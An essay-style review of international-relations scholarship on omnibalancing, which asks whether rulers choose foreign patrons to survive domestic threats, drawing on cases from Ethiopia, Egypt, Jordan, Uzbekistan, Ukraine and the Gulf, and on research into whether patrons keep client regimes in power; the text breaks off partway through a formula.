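David held that Mengistu acted to survive and that Marxism had little to do with it. He cited specialists of very different political views who agreed. He also noted that by the time he was writing, Mengistu had retreated from Marxism-Leninism and restored military ties with Israel, just as Soviet support was falling. This is weak evidence about Mengistu's motives in 1976, because he could have stopped believing in Marxism over the next fifteen years, as much of the Soviet leadership did.

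Later research finds real ideological ties. Anderson-Jaquest (2002), in *Restructuring the Soviet-Ethiopian Relationship*, attributes the special relationship largely to Cold War competition and "ideological bonding" between the ruling elites. Both governments had followed a revolution against a monarchy, and both ruled a multinational former empire whose people were mostly peasants. Yordanov shows that the Derg nationalised land and industry in March 1975, 21 months before the first Soviet arms deal, and that East German officials thought these reforms premature. In the same year, Ethiopian ministries, schools and universities asked the Soviet embassy for so much Marxist literature that it distributed about 30,000 volumes.

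Some of this enthusiasm may have been meant to win Soviet aid. Moscow expected governments to earn large-scale military aid through political and cultural cooperation, so a ruler who wanted tanks had a reason to talk about socialism. The Derg asked for weapons a year before it published the April 1976 programme that convinced Soviet observers it was serious. But the land reform is hard to explain as a bid for aid, because it provoked resistance across the country when Moscow was offering little in return. Ideology may therefore have helped create the domestic danger that made a patron so valuable.

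The motives are easier to separate when they conflicted. According to Remnek, Ethiopia was urgently trying to restore its military ties with the United States in September 1977, when the Somali army was deep inside the Ogaden. At home, meanwhile, the Derg was fighting a rival party that was also Marxist. One would not expect either policy from a government that put ideology first.

Anderson-Jaquest argues that the relationship lasted only as long as it was useful to both elites, so she does not put ideology first either. Shared beliefs seem to explain more about the Soviet side, since Mengistu's need for arms is enough to explain why he asked for them. The Soviets had two years of evidence that the Derg was becoming Marxist, and their diplomats came to see Mengistu as its member most committed to socialism. This helps to explain why they armed a government whose survival they doubted.

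### What the alignment did to Ethiopia

David also pointed out that aligning with Moscow made Ethiopia's problems worse. The first sign was Somalia's invasion, launched partly in response to the Soviet deals. It was a much larger foreign war than any Ethiopia had faced under the Derg. In the terms of the earlier example, Mengistu had accepted a higher foreign risk to lower the domestic one, although he probably did not realise how much higher it would be.

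Soviet and Cuban help then won the war in the Ogaden, but it made compromise elsewhere less likely. The Derg had published a nine-point plan for Eritrean autonomy, but two years after the victory the plan was nearly defunct. Remnek, writing at that time, thought Soviet weapons might have encouraged Mengistu to seek military solutions to political problems. In 1987 the Middle East research organisation MERIP put Ethiopia's purchases of Soviet arms since 1977 at close to $4 billion. Nearly half the army was still tied down in Eritrea. MERIP considered the wars and the arms purchases the main causes of the famine of 1984–85. Anderson-Jaquest adds that Soviet support for large agricultural projects helped the government justify diverting scarce resources from where people needed them most.

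Mengistu stayed in power until May 1991, fourteen years after he became chairman. His interests and the country's had diverged almost completely. But this does not prove that he knowingly sacrificed the country's interests to his own in 1976, when he may have believed that Soviet arms would save both himself and the country. Moscow was also not solely responsible for the harm, since it wanted a negotiated settlement in Eritrea far more than Mengistu did.

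### Why did Sadat leave Moscow for Washington?

Sadat took several years to change patrons, which makes his reasons harder to date. He became president in October 1970, after Gamal Abdel Nasser died in late September. In May 1971 he arrested a group of powerful rivals, including the recently dismissed vice-president, Ali Sabri, whom many regarded as pro-Soviet. Later that month he signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. In July 1972 he expelled most of his Soviet military advisers, but Soviet arms kept coming, and he used them to attack Israel in October 1973.

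Sadat clearly moved to the American side only after the 1973 war. American mediators arranged partial Israeli withdrawals in 1974 and 1975. Sadat cancelled the Soviet treaty in March 1976, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979. In return he received the Sinai in stages, American weapons and, from the mid-1970s, roughly a billion dollars a year in American aid.

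David's explanation begins with Sadat's weakness at home. *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments* (Barnett and Levy, 1991) collects much of the evidence for it. When Sadat took office, Egypt already owed the Soviet Union about $1.7 billion for weapons and $380 million in other debts. The government's overall deficit rose from 194 million Egyptian pounds in 1971 to 315 million in 1972, even excluding most of the defence budget. People protested against the stalemate of neither war nor peace, and a group of officers planned to arrest Sadat and the rest of the leadership.

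Sadat needed money as much as weapons, and the United States could give him more of it than the Soviet Union could. Ending the conflict with Israel would also relieve the budget and remove the grievance behind much of the unrest. By this account, Sadat appeased the secondary threat, Israel and the United States, so that he could deal with the primary threat at home.

This reading has some support in Sadat's autobiography, where he blamed the unrest partly on Soviet-backed plots. If he believed this at the time, he thought Moscow was helping his domestic enemies as well as arming his country, and breaking with Moscow was a way to protect himself. But the book appeared in 1978, after he had changed sides and needed to justify the switch.

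The external explanation is simpler. Israel occupied Egyptian territory, and Egypt had failed to recover it with Soviet weapons. Israel depended on the United States for arms and money, so only Washington could press it to withdraw. Sadat liked to say that the Americans held 99% of the cards. His national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, told Barnett in an interview that the expulsion of the Soviet advisers was meant to show Washington that Sadat was ready to talk. If this explanation is right, an Egyptian president who was secure at home and had a full treasury would have done much the same.

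The political scientist Shibley Telhami defended a version of this view in a 1990 book on the Camp David negotiations, where he distanced himself from historians who gave domestic politics a large role. Balance-of-threat theory does not fit the case as easily, because Sadat moved towards the patron of the state that most threatened him. But he did so to remove the threat, and he got the territory back, so it would be odd to call the move surrender.

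The riots of January 1977 are the most dramatic evidence that Sadat was in danger at home. When his government cut subsidies on bread and other basic goods, crowds attacked public buildings and dozens of people died. Sadat sent in the army and restored the subsidies. Ten months later he visited Jerusalem. The riots may well have made him hurry, but they cannot explain why he turned to Washington, because he had cancelled the Soviet treaty the year before. Any domestic explanation has to rest on the quieter troubles of the early 1970s, when he already had the external reason to change patrons.

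In Egypt, unlike Ethiopia, the order of events does little to separate the two explanations. Recovering the Sinai was good for both the country and Sadat, whose subjects blamed their rulers for losing it. The theory makes a distinctive prediction only where the interests of country and ruler conflict, as they later did. After making peace with Israel, Egypt lost its place in the Arab League and most of its aid from Arab states. The peace also angered the Islamists who assassinated Sadat in October 1981. If he chose his patron mainly for his own safety, he badly misjudged the danger from Islamists.

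### Barnett and Levy's trade-off

Barnett and Levy offer a third explanation, which combines foreign and domestic causes. In their account, a government that must strengthen itself against an external threat can raise resources at home, through taxes, conscription and arms production, or get them from an ally.

Mobilising resources at home and relying on an ally both have drawbacks. Higher taxes take money from people whose support the government needs, and reduce the investment on which future revenue depends. A larger army gives its officers more political influence. An ally may demand a say in policy, or fail to help when needed. Leaders therefore weigh the loss of independence abroad against the political harm of mobilising resources at home. The balance they choose depends on how serious the foreign threat is, how unstable the country is and how much mobilisation its economy can support.

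Egypt's rearmament after the 1967 war is an example. Israel had destroyed about 80% of Egypt's military equipment. Nasser could have tried to pay for a new army by demanding more money from Egyptians, who had just seen the old one defeated. Instead, the Soviet Union replaced the lost weapons for free and sold Egypt others at half price, on loans it could repay in its own currency over 10 to 15 years. Arms transfers to Egypt rose from about $424 million in 1963–66 to more than $2.2 billion in 1967–73. Nasser became more dependent on Moscow, but he could rearm while demanding less from Egyptians than he otherwise would have had to.

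Moscow's terms got worse under Sadat, because it began to ask for payment in hard currency. Barnett and Levy have to explain why he expelled Soviet advisers in 1972, since a government short of resources does not usually expel its main supplier. They argue that the risk was low, because experts whom Egypt could not replace were allowed to stay under Egyptian command, and the Soviet military wanted to send the Arabs more aid. They think Sadat's personality influenced the method he chose, but that domestic pressure would have forced any Egyptian leader to look abroad for resources.

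Barnett and Levy agree with David that leaders use alliances against domestic as well as foreign threats, and they cite his article for the point. But they differ from him on the role of domestic politics. David argues that a ruler's enemies at home can be the reason he wants a patron. Barnett and Levy argue that rulers usually seek strength because of an enemy abroad, and that domestic weakness makes it harder to meet that enemy alone.

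The two arguments would differ over a ruler who has no serious foreign enemy but fears his own officers. David expects him to look for a protector. Barnett and Levy's trade-off applies much less to him, because he has no foreign threat to mobilise against. Egypt's case does not help us choose between the arguments, because throughout the period it had both a powerful enemy and a strained government.

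Barnett and Levy also combine the survival of state institutions with the survival of the people who run them in their study, though they acknowledge that the two are distinct. Their evidence that Egypt's alignments followed domestic pressures is therefore not evidence that Sadat or Nasser put himself before the country. Their explanation of Egypt seems better than David's, because it accounts for the long Soviet alliance as well as the strains that helped end it, and does not require Sadat to have feared protesters more than Israel. It is less helpful on Ethiopia, where the Derg's most urgent war was inside its own borders.

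However, their study stops in 1973, before the decisive part of Sadat's turn to Washington. It shows that domestic pressures shaped his relations with Moscow, but that they also led him to Camp David is an inference.

### Two cases chosen by the theory's author

David's cases were a hard test of his theory in one respect, because Ethiopia and Egypt both had dangerous foreign enemies, and those threats could plausibly have explained their changes of patron. In Ethiopia, the foreign threat does not explain well the timing of the alignment or the kind of aid that came first. The Ethiopian case shows that the process David described can happen.

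These two cases cannot show how often domestic threats lead rulers to change patrons, because David chose rulers who had changed patrons and whose domestic troubles were well known. Testing whether such troubles cause realignment also requires cases of threatened rulers who kept their patron and secure rulers who found a new one.

Somalia is a useful check, because its ruler changed patrons in the same war and David did not build his argument on him. Mohammed Siad Barre had good reason to value the Soviet Union, which equipped his army and had helped to build his secret police. He expelled its advisers in November 1977 because it was arming Ethiopia, his enemy in the war. He hoped for Western weapons, but Western governments refused to send any while his troops were in the Ogaden. Breaking with an enemy's supplier is much as Walt would predict. A defender of omnibalancing could argue that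 Siad Barre's popularity depended on recovering Somali lands, and officers did try to overthrow him in April 1978, a few weeks after the defeat. But connections like this, drawn after the event, could make the theory fit any case.

A study of completed realignments would also leave out Haile Selassie. In 1973, with famine spreading and the United States losing interest in him, the emperor visited Moscow and got almost nothing. The Derg overthrew him less than a year later. Moscow was reluctant to help the Derg too until the end of 1976, partly because Soviet diplomats doubted that it would survive. The danger that makes a ruler want a patron can therefore also deter the patron. Larger tests of the theory will miss rulers who sought protection and found none unless they record requests as well as agreements.

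## Does the pattern hold in other states and later periods?

*Threats at Home and Abroad* (Edry, Johnson and Leeds 2021), the largest statistical test of whether domestic threats lead governments to seek allies, examines the alliances that governments formed from 1946 to 2009. It covers far more cases than David's two, but it counts only signed treaties, so it leaves out rulers such as Haile Selassie who asked for protection and did not get it.

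### Excluded groups and the treaties governments sign

Edry and colleagues asked whether governments facing more threats were more likely to form alliances, and which kinds they formed.

Earlier researchers had trouble finding a consistent link between foreign threats and alliances, which is a problem for any theory of balancing. They thought this was because many of the threats that worry governments are domestic. If a government signs a treaty because it fears a rebellion, a researcher who measures only foreign enemies will see no reason for the alliance.

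They therefore measured both external threat, the danger a country faces from other states, and internal threat. For internal threat, they looked for ethnic groups excluded from power, whose members have no real share in the national government. Such groups are more likely than others to rebel. Exclusion usually comes before any fighting, so this measure also includes governments that have reason to expect a rebellion but have not had one yet.

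The two kinds of threat led to different treaties:

| Type of pact | What the members promise | What made governments more likely to form one |
|---|---|---|
| Defence pact | To fight for a member under attack | External threat |
| Consultation pact | To confer with each other in a crisis | Excluded groups |
| Neutrality or nonaggression pact | Not to help each other's enemies, or not to attack each other | Excluded groups with large ethnic kin groups abroad |

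Excluded groups had no clear effect on defence pacts. This makes sense because a defence pact usually covers an attack by another state. A government that promised to fight its ally's rebels could be drawn into a civil war that the ally had provoked. A promise to consult, however, lets allies share information and plan a response without committing troops in advance.

The result on ethnic kin is closest to David's reasoning. If an excluded group has many ethnic kin across the border, rebels may find money, recruits and refuge there, and a foreign government may help them. A neutrality or nonaggression pact can discourage such support. Iraq's 1975 agreement with Iran, which ended Iranian support for the Kurds, had the same purpose.

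David's basic claim, that leaders make foreign commitments because of threats at home as well as abroad, therefore holds across many countries. But Edry and colleagues tested whether a government formed a pact and of what kind, not whether it chose the partner best able to deal with the threat, the choice David wanted to explain.

They also did not measure the risk of a coup, which is the danger rulers have most reason to fear. Excluded ethnic groups are potential rebels, but in the figures from Goemans and colleagues, soldiers acting without foreign support removed nearly five times as many leaders as rebels did. The officers and palace rivals who stage coups often belong to groups that already hold power, so a ruler could face a serious risk of a coup in a country with no excluded groups.

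An ethnic rebellion can also break up a country, so a government that cared only about its territory would have good reason to sign the same treaties. The results therefore show that internal threats matter, but not that rulers put themselves first.

States also align without forming alliances, as when Ethiopia began its turn to Moscow with an arms deal in 1976. Visser (2020), in *The Complexity of Alliance Formation*, points out that Arab governments mostly cooperate through loose and shifting understandings, so a study of formal alliances misses much of their cooperation. *The Stadial Model of Alignment Formation (SMAF)* similarly uses the broader term "alignment" so that analysts can count military cooperation with or without a treaty.

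### Ukraine and Uzbekistan between Russia and the West

Miller (2002), in *Sources of Inter-State Alignments*, examined Ukraine and Uzbekistan in the decade after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia was by far the strongest state in the region, and some Russians talked as if the empire might return. The small Baltic states turned firmly to the West, but Uzbekistan and Ukraine moved towards Russia for part of the period. If states balance against the greatest power or threat nearby, all of these neighbours should have resisted Russia, and the strongest were best able to do so.

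Miller explained this by how much danger a leader faced from enemies at home and how much his country's economy depended on Russia, especially for energy. In the early 1990s, Russia was often the only state willing or able to prop up these leaders. His framework predicts four outcomes:

| | High economic dependence on Russia | Low economic dependence on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| High internal threat to the leader | Strongly pro-Russian | Moderately pro-Russian |
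| Low internal threat to the leader | Moderately pro-Russian | Independent, sometimes anti-Russian |

Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, had run the republic in Soviet times. When civil war broke out in neighbouring Tajikistan, he feared that it would spread and joined the Collective Security Treaty, a Russian-led defence agreement. By 1995 Uzbekistan no longer needed Russian oil, and by 1997 the fighting in Tajikistan had died down. Karimov chose not to renew his country's membership in 1999. In the summers of 1999 and 2000, Islamist fighters based in Tajikistan and Afghanistan began to operate in southern Kyrgyzstan and the Ferghana Valley, and he increased security cooperation with Russia again.

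After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Karimov found another protector in the United States, which needed his help for its war in Afghanistan and was willing to help him against the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, the group behind the violence. President Bush mentioned the movement in his speech to Congress on 20 September. Miller thinks he did so mainly to win over a useful ally, and less because the group ranked high among the world's terrorist organisations.

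Karimov moved closer to Russia when the danger rose and away when it fell, which supports David better than a single change of patron would. Economic dependence cannot explain why he moved back in 1999 and 2000, since he had already ended his reliance on Russian oil. But the fighters came across the border, so he may have been responding to a foreign threat. Miller replies that a small band of militants would be a minor danger by Walt's measures, which include power and offensive capability. That is true, but any government would want help against armed men entering its territory, so these events are weak evidence on whether Karimov put himself before Uzbekistan.

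Uzbekistan's shift from the United States to Russia, three years after Miller finished his study, is more revealing. In May 2005 Uzbek troops opened fire on a crowd in the city of Andijan, and even the government put the number of dead at 187. The United States called for an independent investigation, while Russia accepted Karimov's account. In July he told the Americans to leave their air base, and in November he signed a treaty of alliance with Russia. Uzbekistan faced no new foreign enemy that would explain the change. Karimov had quarrelled with the United States over how he could treat his opponents, and he turned to Russia because it did not object.

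Russia and China have since offered this kind of protection openly. In a March 2023 joint statement on Central Asia, they said they would not tolerate "color revolutions" there, meaning popular uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Tolipov (2025) observes that none of the Central Asian states reacted. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a ruler might welcome the protection but not want his citizens to hear that he needs it.

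In Ukraine, economic dependence is a much stronger rival explanation. The country's first president, Leonid Kravchuk, tried to cut economic ties with Russia and lost the 1994 election during the crisis that followed. His successor, Leonid Kuchma, had promised better relations with Moscow, but in office he also carried out enough economic reform to get Western loans. In late 2000, a scandal linked him to the death of a journalist, Georgy Gongadze, and led to unprecedented protests. Miller argues that Kuchma then turned to Russia for support, which produced Ukraine's most pro-Russian alignment in a decade.

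However, Kuchma had started moving toward Russia before the scandal. In September 2000, he replaced his foreign minister, whom Moscow disliked. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had suspended its loans because he had not delivered the reforms it wanted. Ukraine also owed Russia billions of dollars for energy. Without the scandal, he might have drifted the same way, though perhaps more slowly.

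The two explanations are also connected, because the way Kuchma protected himself at home helped create the dependence that limited his choices abroad. Miller found that Kuchma kept power by handing out economic favours to influential businessmen and officials, who opposed reforms that would have ended their privileges. Because reform stalled, Kuchma lost Western money and the country became more reliant on Russia. Russia was also considerably more tolerant of corruption and stalled reform than the United States, although Miller considers this a difference of degree.

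Kuzio similarly argues in *Neither East Nor West* that Kuchma's security policy had no ideological foundation and that Kuchma changed his mind about joining Western institutions to suit his personal interests. This supports David's focus on the leader, but it only partly supports omnibalancing, because personal interests can include money and reputation as well as survival.

Miller developed the argument further in a 2005 *Security Studies* article with Arkady Toritsyn and in his own book based on the same two factors. He had described his original cases as tests of plausibility and wanted other researchers to try the framework elsewhere. He excluded the Baltic states because they had embraced reform and reoriented their economies towards the West. That exclusion is a reason for caution, because all three had depended on Russian energy without adopting a pro-Russian policy.

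Estonia and Latvia are also exceptions to the pattern that Edry and colleagues found. Many of their Russian-speaking residents, who had a very large ethnic kin group in neighbouring Russia, did not automatically receive citizenship after independence. Both governments sought protection against Russia and joined NATO in 2004, as Walt would expect of states with a powerful and possibly hostile neighbour.

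### The Gulf and the neighbour who can reach your subjects

The rulers Miller studied mostly needed help against people who were already fighting or protesting. In the Gulf, rulers have also chosen partners to stop a foreign government from stirring up their subjects. Gause restates this argument in the Middle East Policy Council's *Threats and Threat Perceptions in the Persian Gulf Region*. He describes ethnic, sectarian, tribal and ideological ties across borders that a hostile government can use. Iran, for instance, supported Shia revolutionary groups in Iraq, Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in the 1980s.

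Shared beliefs can therefore make a neighbour more dangerous. Branches of the Baath party ruled both Syria and Iraq, and each supported dissident Baathists in the other's country. When Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, Syria sided with Iran, a non-Arab Islamic republic. Gause attributes this choice to the Syrian rulers' fear of Iraqi interference in their domestic politics. But Iraq was also a strong and hostile state on Syria's border, so Walt would have predicted the same choice.

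Jordan backed Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. MERIP's *Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (2000), by the political scientist Curtis Ryan, attributes this partly to the monarchy's constant fear of unrest against royal rule, which Iran's revolution could inspire. Many Jordanians disliked the decision, and the government had to campaign to win them over. This suggests that King Hussein feared the spread of the revolution more than some public discontent. But Jordan also benefited economically. Iraq had started to offer it economic support on a scale that Syria, its previous partner, could not match, and the war brought a boom in trade through the port of Aqaba.

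Gause emphasises rulers' perceptions, which can be wrong about foreign dangers too. In 1990 Kuwait's leaders thought Saddam Hussein might seize an oil field or two islands and then bargain, but he occupied the whole country. Gause calls such underestimates rare and treats them as a puzzle, since rulers usually exaggerate how hostile their neighbours are.

### Jordan in the crisis of 1990–91

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait forced every government in the region to take a position. Egypt, Syria and the Gulf monarchies joined the American-led coalition, but Jordan did not. King Hussein called for Iraq to withdraw, continued to recognise Kuwait's government and kept his army neutral. Washington and the Gulf states nevertheless saw him as siding with Iraq.

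Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg examined this decision in a 1997 article in *Security Studies*, treating Jordan as a case of interrelated threats, in which a ruler cannot respond to a danger abroad without affecting the one he faces at home. In 1989, austerity measures required by the International Monetary Fund set off riots. The king responded by loosening press restrictions and holding parliamentary elections, in which Islamist opposition candidates did well. When the crisis came a year later, both the new parliament and the public strongly favoured Iraq. According to MERIP, the government had to ask whether it could avoid supporting Saddam.

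The king's position kept him popular but badly hurt the country. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait cut off aid. Tourism collapsed, and traffic through Aqaba eventually almost stopped. The Gulf states expelled several hundred thousand Jordanians and Palestinians who worked there.

This is an unusual form of omnibalancing. In David's theory, a ruler typically appeases a foreign power so that he can concentrate on his enemies at home. King Hussein did nearly the reverse, offending powerful foreign friends to avoid turning his own subjects against him. He still put the domestic threat first, but dealt with it by giving way to his subjects.

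One of at least three rival explanations is that Jordan was a weak state next to a strong one. *Bringing the Leader Back In* (Minami, 2012) describes this view and then criticises it. On this view, Jordan was close to Iraq and could not defend itself, so it bandwagoned in the hope of avoiding an attack. The Washington Institute's *Who Lost Jordan?* (1990), published during the crisis, likewise took the king's tilt towards Iraq as evidence that he thought Iraq was the stronger side. But "bandwagoning" is a strong word for what the king did, since he rejected Iraq's annexation of Kuwait and gave Saddam no troops.

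Another explanation is trade. In 1989 Jordan bought 17.3% of its imports from Iraq and sent Iraq 23.2% of its exports. Jordan also got most of its oil from Iraq without paying cash, because Iraq deducted the cost from its wartime debts to Jordan. Breaking with Iraq would have hurt the whole country, whoever ruled it. But staying out of the coalition also did Jordan great harm, and the king may not have foreseen how severely the Gulf states would react.

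Minami argues that King Hussein's choice depended on how he understood the crisis and Jordan's role in it, so another king in the same position might have chosen differently. Minami agrees with David that analysts should study the leader, but disagrees that the leader's main goal must be survival.

In November 1990, the Washington Institute's *Jordan Extended Crisis Heightened Threat* described the king as playing both sides. He wanted to avoid antagonising Iraq and its supporters in Jordan, but he also wanted Saudi money and American strategic backing. On this account, the foreign and domestic dangers both gave him reason to follow the same policy, so it is very hard to tell which of them determined his choice.

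Jordan's later choices offer a little more evidence. Within four years of the Gulf War, King Hussein had signed a peace treaty with Israel, and in 1996 he let Iraqi opposition groups open offices in Amman. Jordanians had not turned against Iraq, and in 1998 some rioted partly over the international sanctions on it. In 2003, Hussein's son, King Abdullah, sided with the United States when it invaded Iraq, although the war was deeply unpopular in Jordan. Public opinion was therefore not enough to keep the monarchy on Iraq's side once Iraq was weaker and the United States had more to offer. It probably mattered more in 1990 because the 1989 riots had just shown how dangerous an angry public could be.

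Whether the king's interests conflicted with Jordan's is also debatable. In *A King's Art*, Mufti asks whether the king's policies served the state or the dynasty, and considers his ties with Iraq and radical Islamic organisations problematic from a Western point of view but good for Jordan. If so, the case shows a ruler responding to domestic pressure, but not sacrificing his country to save himself.

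Visser compared eight cases in the same crisis, with several small Gulf states grouped as one. In seven of them, the government faced internal threats as well as the external one from Iraq. She concludes that balance-of-threat theory must include internal threats. Her comparison also raises a problem for omnibalancing, because Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Yemen all had internal threats, but only the first three joined the coalition. To predict what a ruler will do, one has to know not only that he has domestic enemies but also what they want and which foreign power can help or hurt him.

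Visser defines internal threat broadly, including economic difficulties and even a government's loss of leadership in the region. By that standard, few governments are ever free of internal threats. She also found that outside pressure, including coercive diplomacy, influenced every government she studied. Some of what looks like a ruler's response to his own people may therefore be a response to foreign threats and offers.

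### When part of the regime helps the enemy

In all these cases, the analyst treats the ruler as the decision-maker and assumes that his officials carry out his decisions. Quirk questions that assumption in his study of American alliances with Colombia from 1980 to 2010 and Afghanistan from 2001 to 2012. He did fieldwork and interviews in both countries for the study.

He calls these "internal threat alliances" because the common enemy is inside the weaker country. A government that gives in to the enemy leaves a traditional alliance, but an internal threat alliance can continue even while some officials make deals with the rebels their leaders are fighting.

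The usual reasons for siding with an enemy are fear and the hope of gain. Quirk adds personal networks, because officials in weak states hold power by exchanging favours with local allies. A police chief whose position depends on a local strongman may protect him even if the strongman is helping the insurgents. The great power therefore has to deal with many actors. It may work with the leadership against disloyal officials, or bypass the leadership and work with officials who still cooperate.

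The campaign of Ernesto Samper, Colombia's president in the mid-1990s, had received millions of dollars from the Cali cocaine cartel. The United States cancelled his visa in 1996 but kept supporting the Colombian national police in their fight against drug traffickers. Someone who looked only at relations between the two presidents might conclude that the alliance had broken down, but much of the practical cooperation continued.

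David moved the analysis from the state to the leader, and Quirk's findings suggest that it sometimes has to extend to the leader's officials. A ruler can decide which great power to invite in, but he can't necessarily make his officials fight on its side. Each official may, like the ruler, be weighing who can protect him and who can remove him.

Corruption is a simpler explanation for much of this. A policeman who takes a trafficker's money may not fear anyone and may have no political aim. Quirk's argument is strongest where officials would lose their positions if they stopped cooperating with the enemy, and weaker where they just wanted the money.

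Afghanistan is also poor evidence on how rulers choose patrons. Hamid Karzai came to power after the United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001, so the United States helped to create his regime before that regime could choose a patron. The case is better evidence for Quirk's claim that leaders keep putting their own survival first after an alliance has formed. David's theory is mainly about the choice of partner, and Quirk extends that reasoning to how partners behave afterwards.

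### Does the theory apply to democracies?

Colombia is a useful case because it has chosen its presidents in regular elections since 1958. Miller cites Álvaro Uribe, elected in 2002, who strengthened ties with the United States to obtain money, military equipment and training for the war against left-wing insurgents. Domestic enemies therefore influenced the foreign alignment of an elected government.

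But nothing here suggests that Uribe put himself before his country. Armed groups controlled parts of Colombia, and almost any president would have wanted help against them. Uribe left office in 2010 after the constitutional court refused to let him run for a third term. A leader who can step down safely has much less reason to sacrifice his country's interests to protect himself.

Two claims in David's theory therefore need separate treatment. The first, that internal threats influence alignment, seems to apply to democracies, at least to those with serious violence at home. The second, that leaders will protect themselves at the country's expense, depends on what happens to them when they lose power, so leaders should be much less likely to do this where they can expect to retire in peace. Edry and colleagues included democracies in their data, but an overall average cannot show whether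 internal threats matter as much in democracies as elsewhere.

Elections also make it harder to decide what counts as a threat. In writing about Ukraine, Miller cites Kravchuk's 1994 election defeat as part of the evidence that leaders face political danger. The danger to Karimov was armed violence. If both count equally, "omnibalancing" becomes as broad a term as it is when Drezner applies it to members of Congress. The term is more useful if it is reserved for leaders who risk irregular removal and the punishment that often follows.

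Governments between the two types may be especially exposed. Jordan's political opening in 1989 gave people a parliament and newspapers in which to express support for Iraq, but no way to replace the king peacefully. He faced more criticism than before, and could still be overthrown if it turned into a revolt. This is one case, and the king's other problems in 1990 could explain his caution just as well.

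### Rich states and recent revisions

Democracy limits the theory more than wealth does. The Gulf monarchies are among the richest states in the world, but small families rule them and cannot be voted out. Al-Jufairi argues in a brief for the Fiker Institute (2026) that these states practise omnibalancing by using foreign partnerships to guard against political instability. They combine this with hedging, cultivating ties with several powers to avoid depending fully on one.

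Rich rulers need different things from a patron than poor ones do. A poor ruler may want a patron to pay his soldiers, whereas a Gulf monarch can pay them himself and also spend heavily on his subjects. But he cannot easily buy protection from a much larger neighbour. If his wealth makes him secure at home, he should behave much as Walt describes.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 put the Gulf states in this position. Al-Jufairi calls it a stress test, because they had to defend their territory against Iranian strikes while managing their ties with the United States. During the fighting, the most urgent threat was external, so the war provides little evidence about whether domestic fears drove their earlier choices. It does show that a ruler's ranking of threats can change within days.

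*The Reconfiguration of Sunni Alignments (2026)*, an article in *Middle East Policy*, proposes a more elaborate theory. It tries to explain why Saudi Arabia became openly hostile to the United Arab Emirates, a close partner, in late 2025, although the Emirates' capabilities, behaviour and ideology had not recently changed. The article argues that each regime has a hierarchy of threats, from moderate to existential. The first layer consists of ideologies that cross borders and the regime's own weakness, and the last consists of the policies of great powers.

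The article tests this on relations between Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Shared ideology helped bring the three together, but they ranked their threats differently and so were not equally willing to help one another. This explanation improves on the original theory, which explains more about why a ruler finds a partner than about why two partners with similar fears fall out.

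However, analysts can easily adjust a ranking of perceived threats to fit what happened, so the explanation is convincing only if evidence from before the quarrel shows how each government ranked its threats.

Other scholars have added omnibalancing to older theories. Türk studied Iran under the Pahlavi shahs, who ruled until the 1979 revolution. In the 1960s, Iran stayed close to the United States but also improved relations with the Soviet Union and bought arms from it. Türk finds that threat perception was the main influence on Iran's policy, and that Walt's theory explains much more when combined with omnibalancing and hedging. Almost any theory explains more when combined with two others, but it is harder to say in advance which of the three should apply.

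## Does a foreign patron keep a ruler in power?

A foreign patron can keep a ruler in power, but most great powers have done so unreliably. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) studied dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 and found no association between their survival and sponsorship by the United States, France or the United Kingdom. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk that a regime would collapse. David's theory is about why rulers look for patrons, so it can be right even if patrons often fail to keep them in power.

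### Why Soviet clients lasted longer

Scholars had generally assumed that great powers prop up client dictatorships, but had not tested this systematically. Casey compiled a dataset of all the autocratic client regimes of the postwar period. It leaves out democracies such as West Germany, which the United States protected throughout the Cold War.

Casey attributes the difference to how well each patron protected its clients from coups. The Soviet Union helped its clients copy the controls it used on its own army. Political officers inside military units reported to the ruling party, and a security service modelled on the KGB watched for plots. An officer planning a coup had to recruit others without knowing which of them were informers. The United States and its allies did not impose such controls. The Americans encouraged clients to build cohesive professional armies under their own commanders,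 and such armies are well placed to seize power.

Casey goes further in his 2024 book *Up in Arms*, arguing that Western military aid provided the conditions for armies to take over during the Cold War, according to the summary in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). This claim and the article's finding of no overall association can both be true if the aid reduces the danger from rebels about as much as it increases the danger from officers.

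Soviet methods could protect a ruler from his officers but did little to help him win a war, as Ethiopia shows. In May 1989, senior officers tried to overthrow Mengistu while he was on his way to East Germany. Loyal forces crushed the attempt, but Mengistu's army was already losing to rebels in the north, and Soviet support was ending. He later had twelve generals executed, which probably made the war harder to win. The rebels captured the capital two years after the coup attempt.

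Selection could explain part of Casey's result. If Moscow usually avoided weak governments, as it avoided the Derg at first, its clients would have survived longer even without effective help. Washington may have stepped in when friendly governments were already in trouble, which would make its aid look useless even if it worked. Some Soviet clients, such as North Vietnam, had also built party control into their armies while fighting for power, so they might have avoided coups without Soviet advice. Ethiopia is better evidence for Casey's explanation, because its army was much older than its alignment with Moscow.

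Western patrons have also rescued rulers, which Casey's averages do not show. In February 1964, soldiers deposed President Léon M'ba of Gabon, and French troops restored him within two days. He remained president until he died in 1967. Foreign ties other than Soviet sponsorship have mattered too. *Ties to the Rest*, by Oisín Tansey, Kevin Koehler and Alexander Schmotz, reports that links with other autocracies systematically affect how long authoritarian regimes last. These links include much more than a great power's patronage, so this finding does not conflict with Casey's.

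Casey measured the survival of regimes, and a regime can outlive its leader. For a ruler, this is the most important limit of the research. Hafizullah Amin, the communist leader of Afghanistan, repeatedly asked Moscow for troops in 1979. They came in December, killed him and installed a rival from his own party, which held power for another twelve years. In a count of regimes, Amin's would appear as a Soviet client that survived.

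### Why a promise of protection is hard to believe

A ruler usually makes concessions to a foreign patron before he needs its protection. When the crisis comes, the patron already has what he gave and must decide whether to risk lives and money to protect him. No court can make it keep its word, and a ruler who has fallen can't punish it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides might gain from a promise, but one of them will later benefit from breaking it.

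A simple calculation shows when a patron will be tempted. Let b be the value to the patron of keeping the present ruler, s the value of dealing with his likely successor, and c the cost of defending him. Let p be the amount by which defending him raises his chance of survival. Considering only its own gains, the patron will defend him if

p × (b − s) > c

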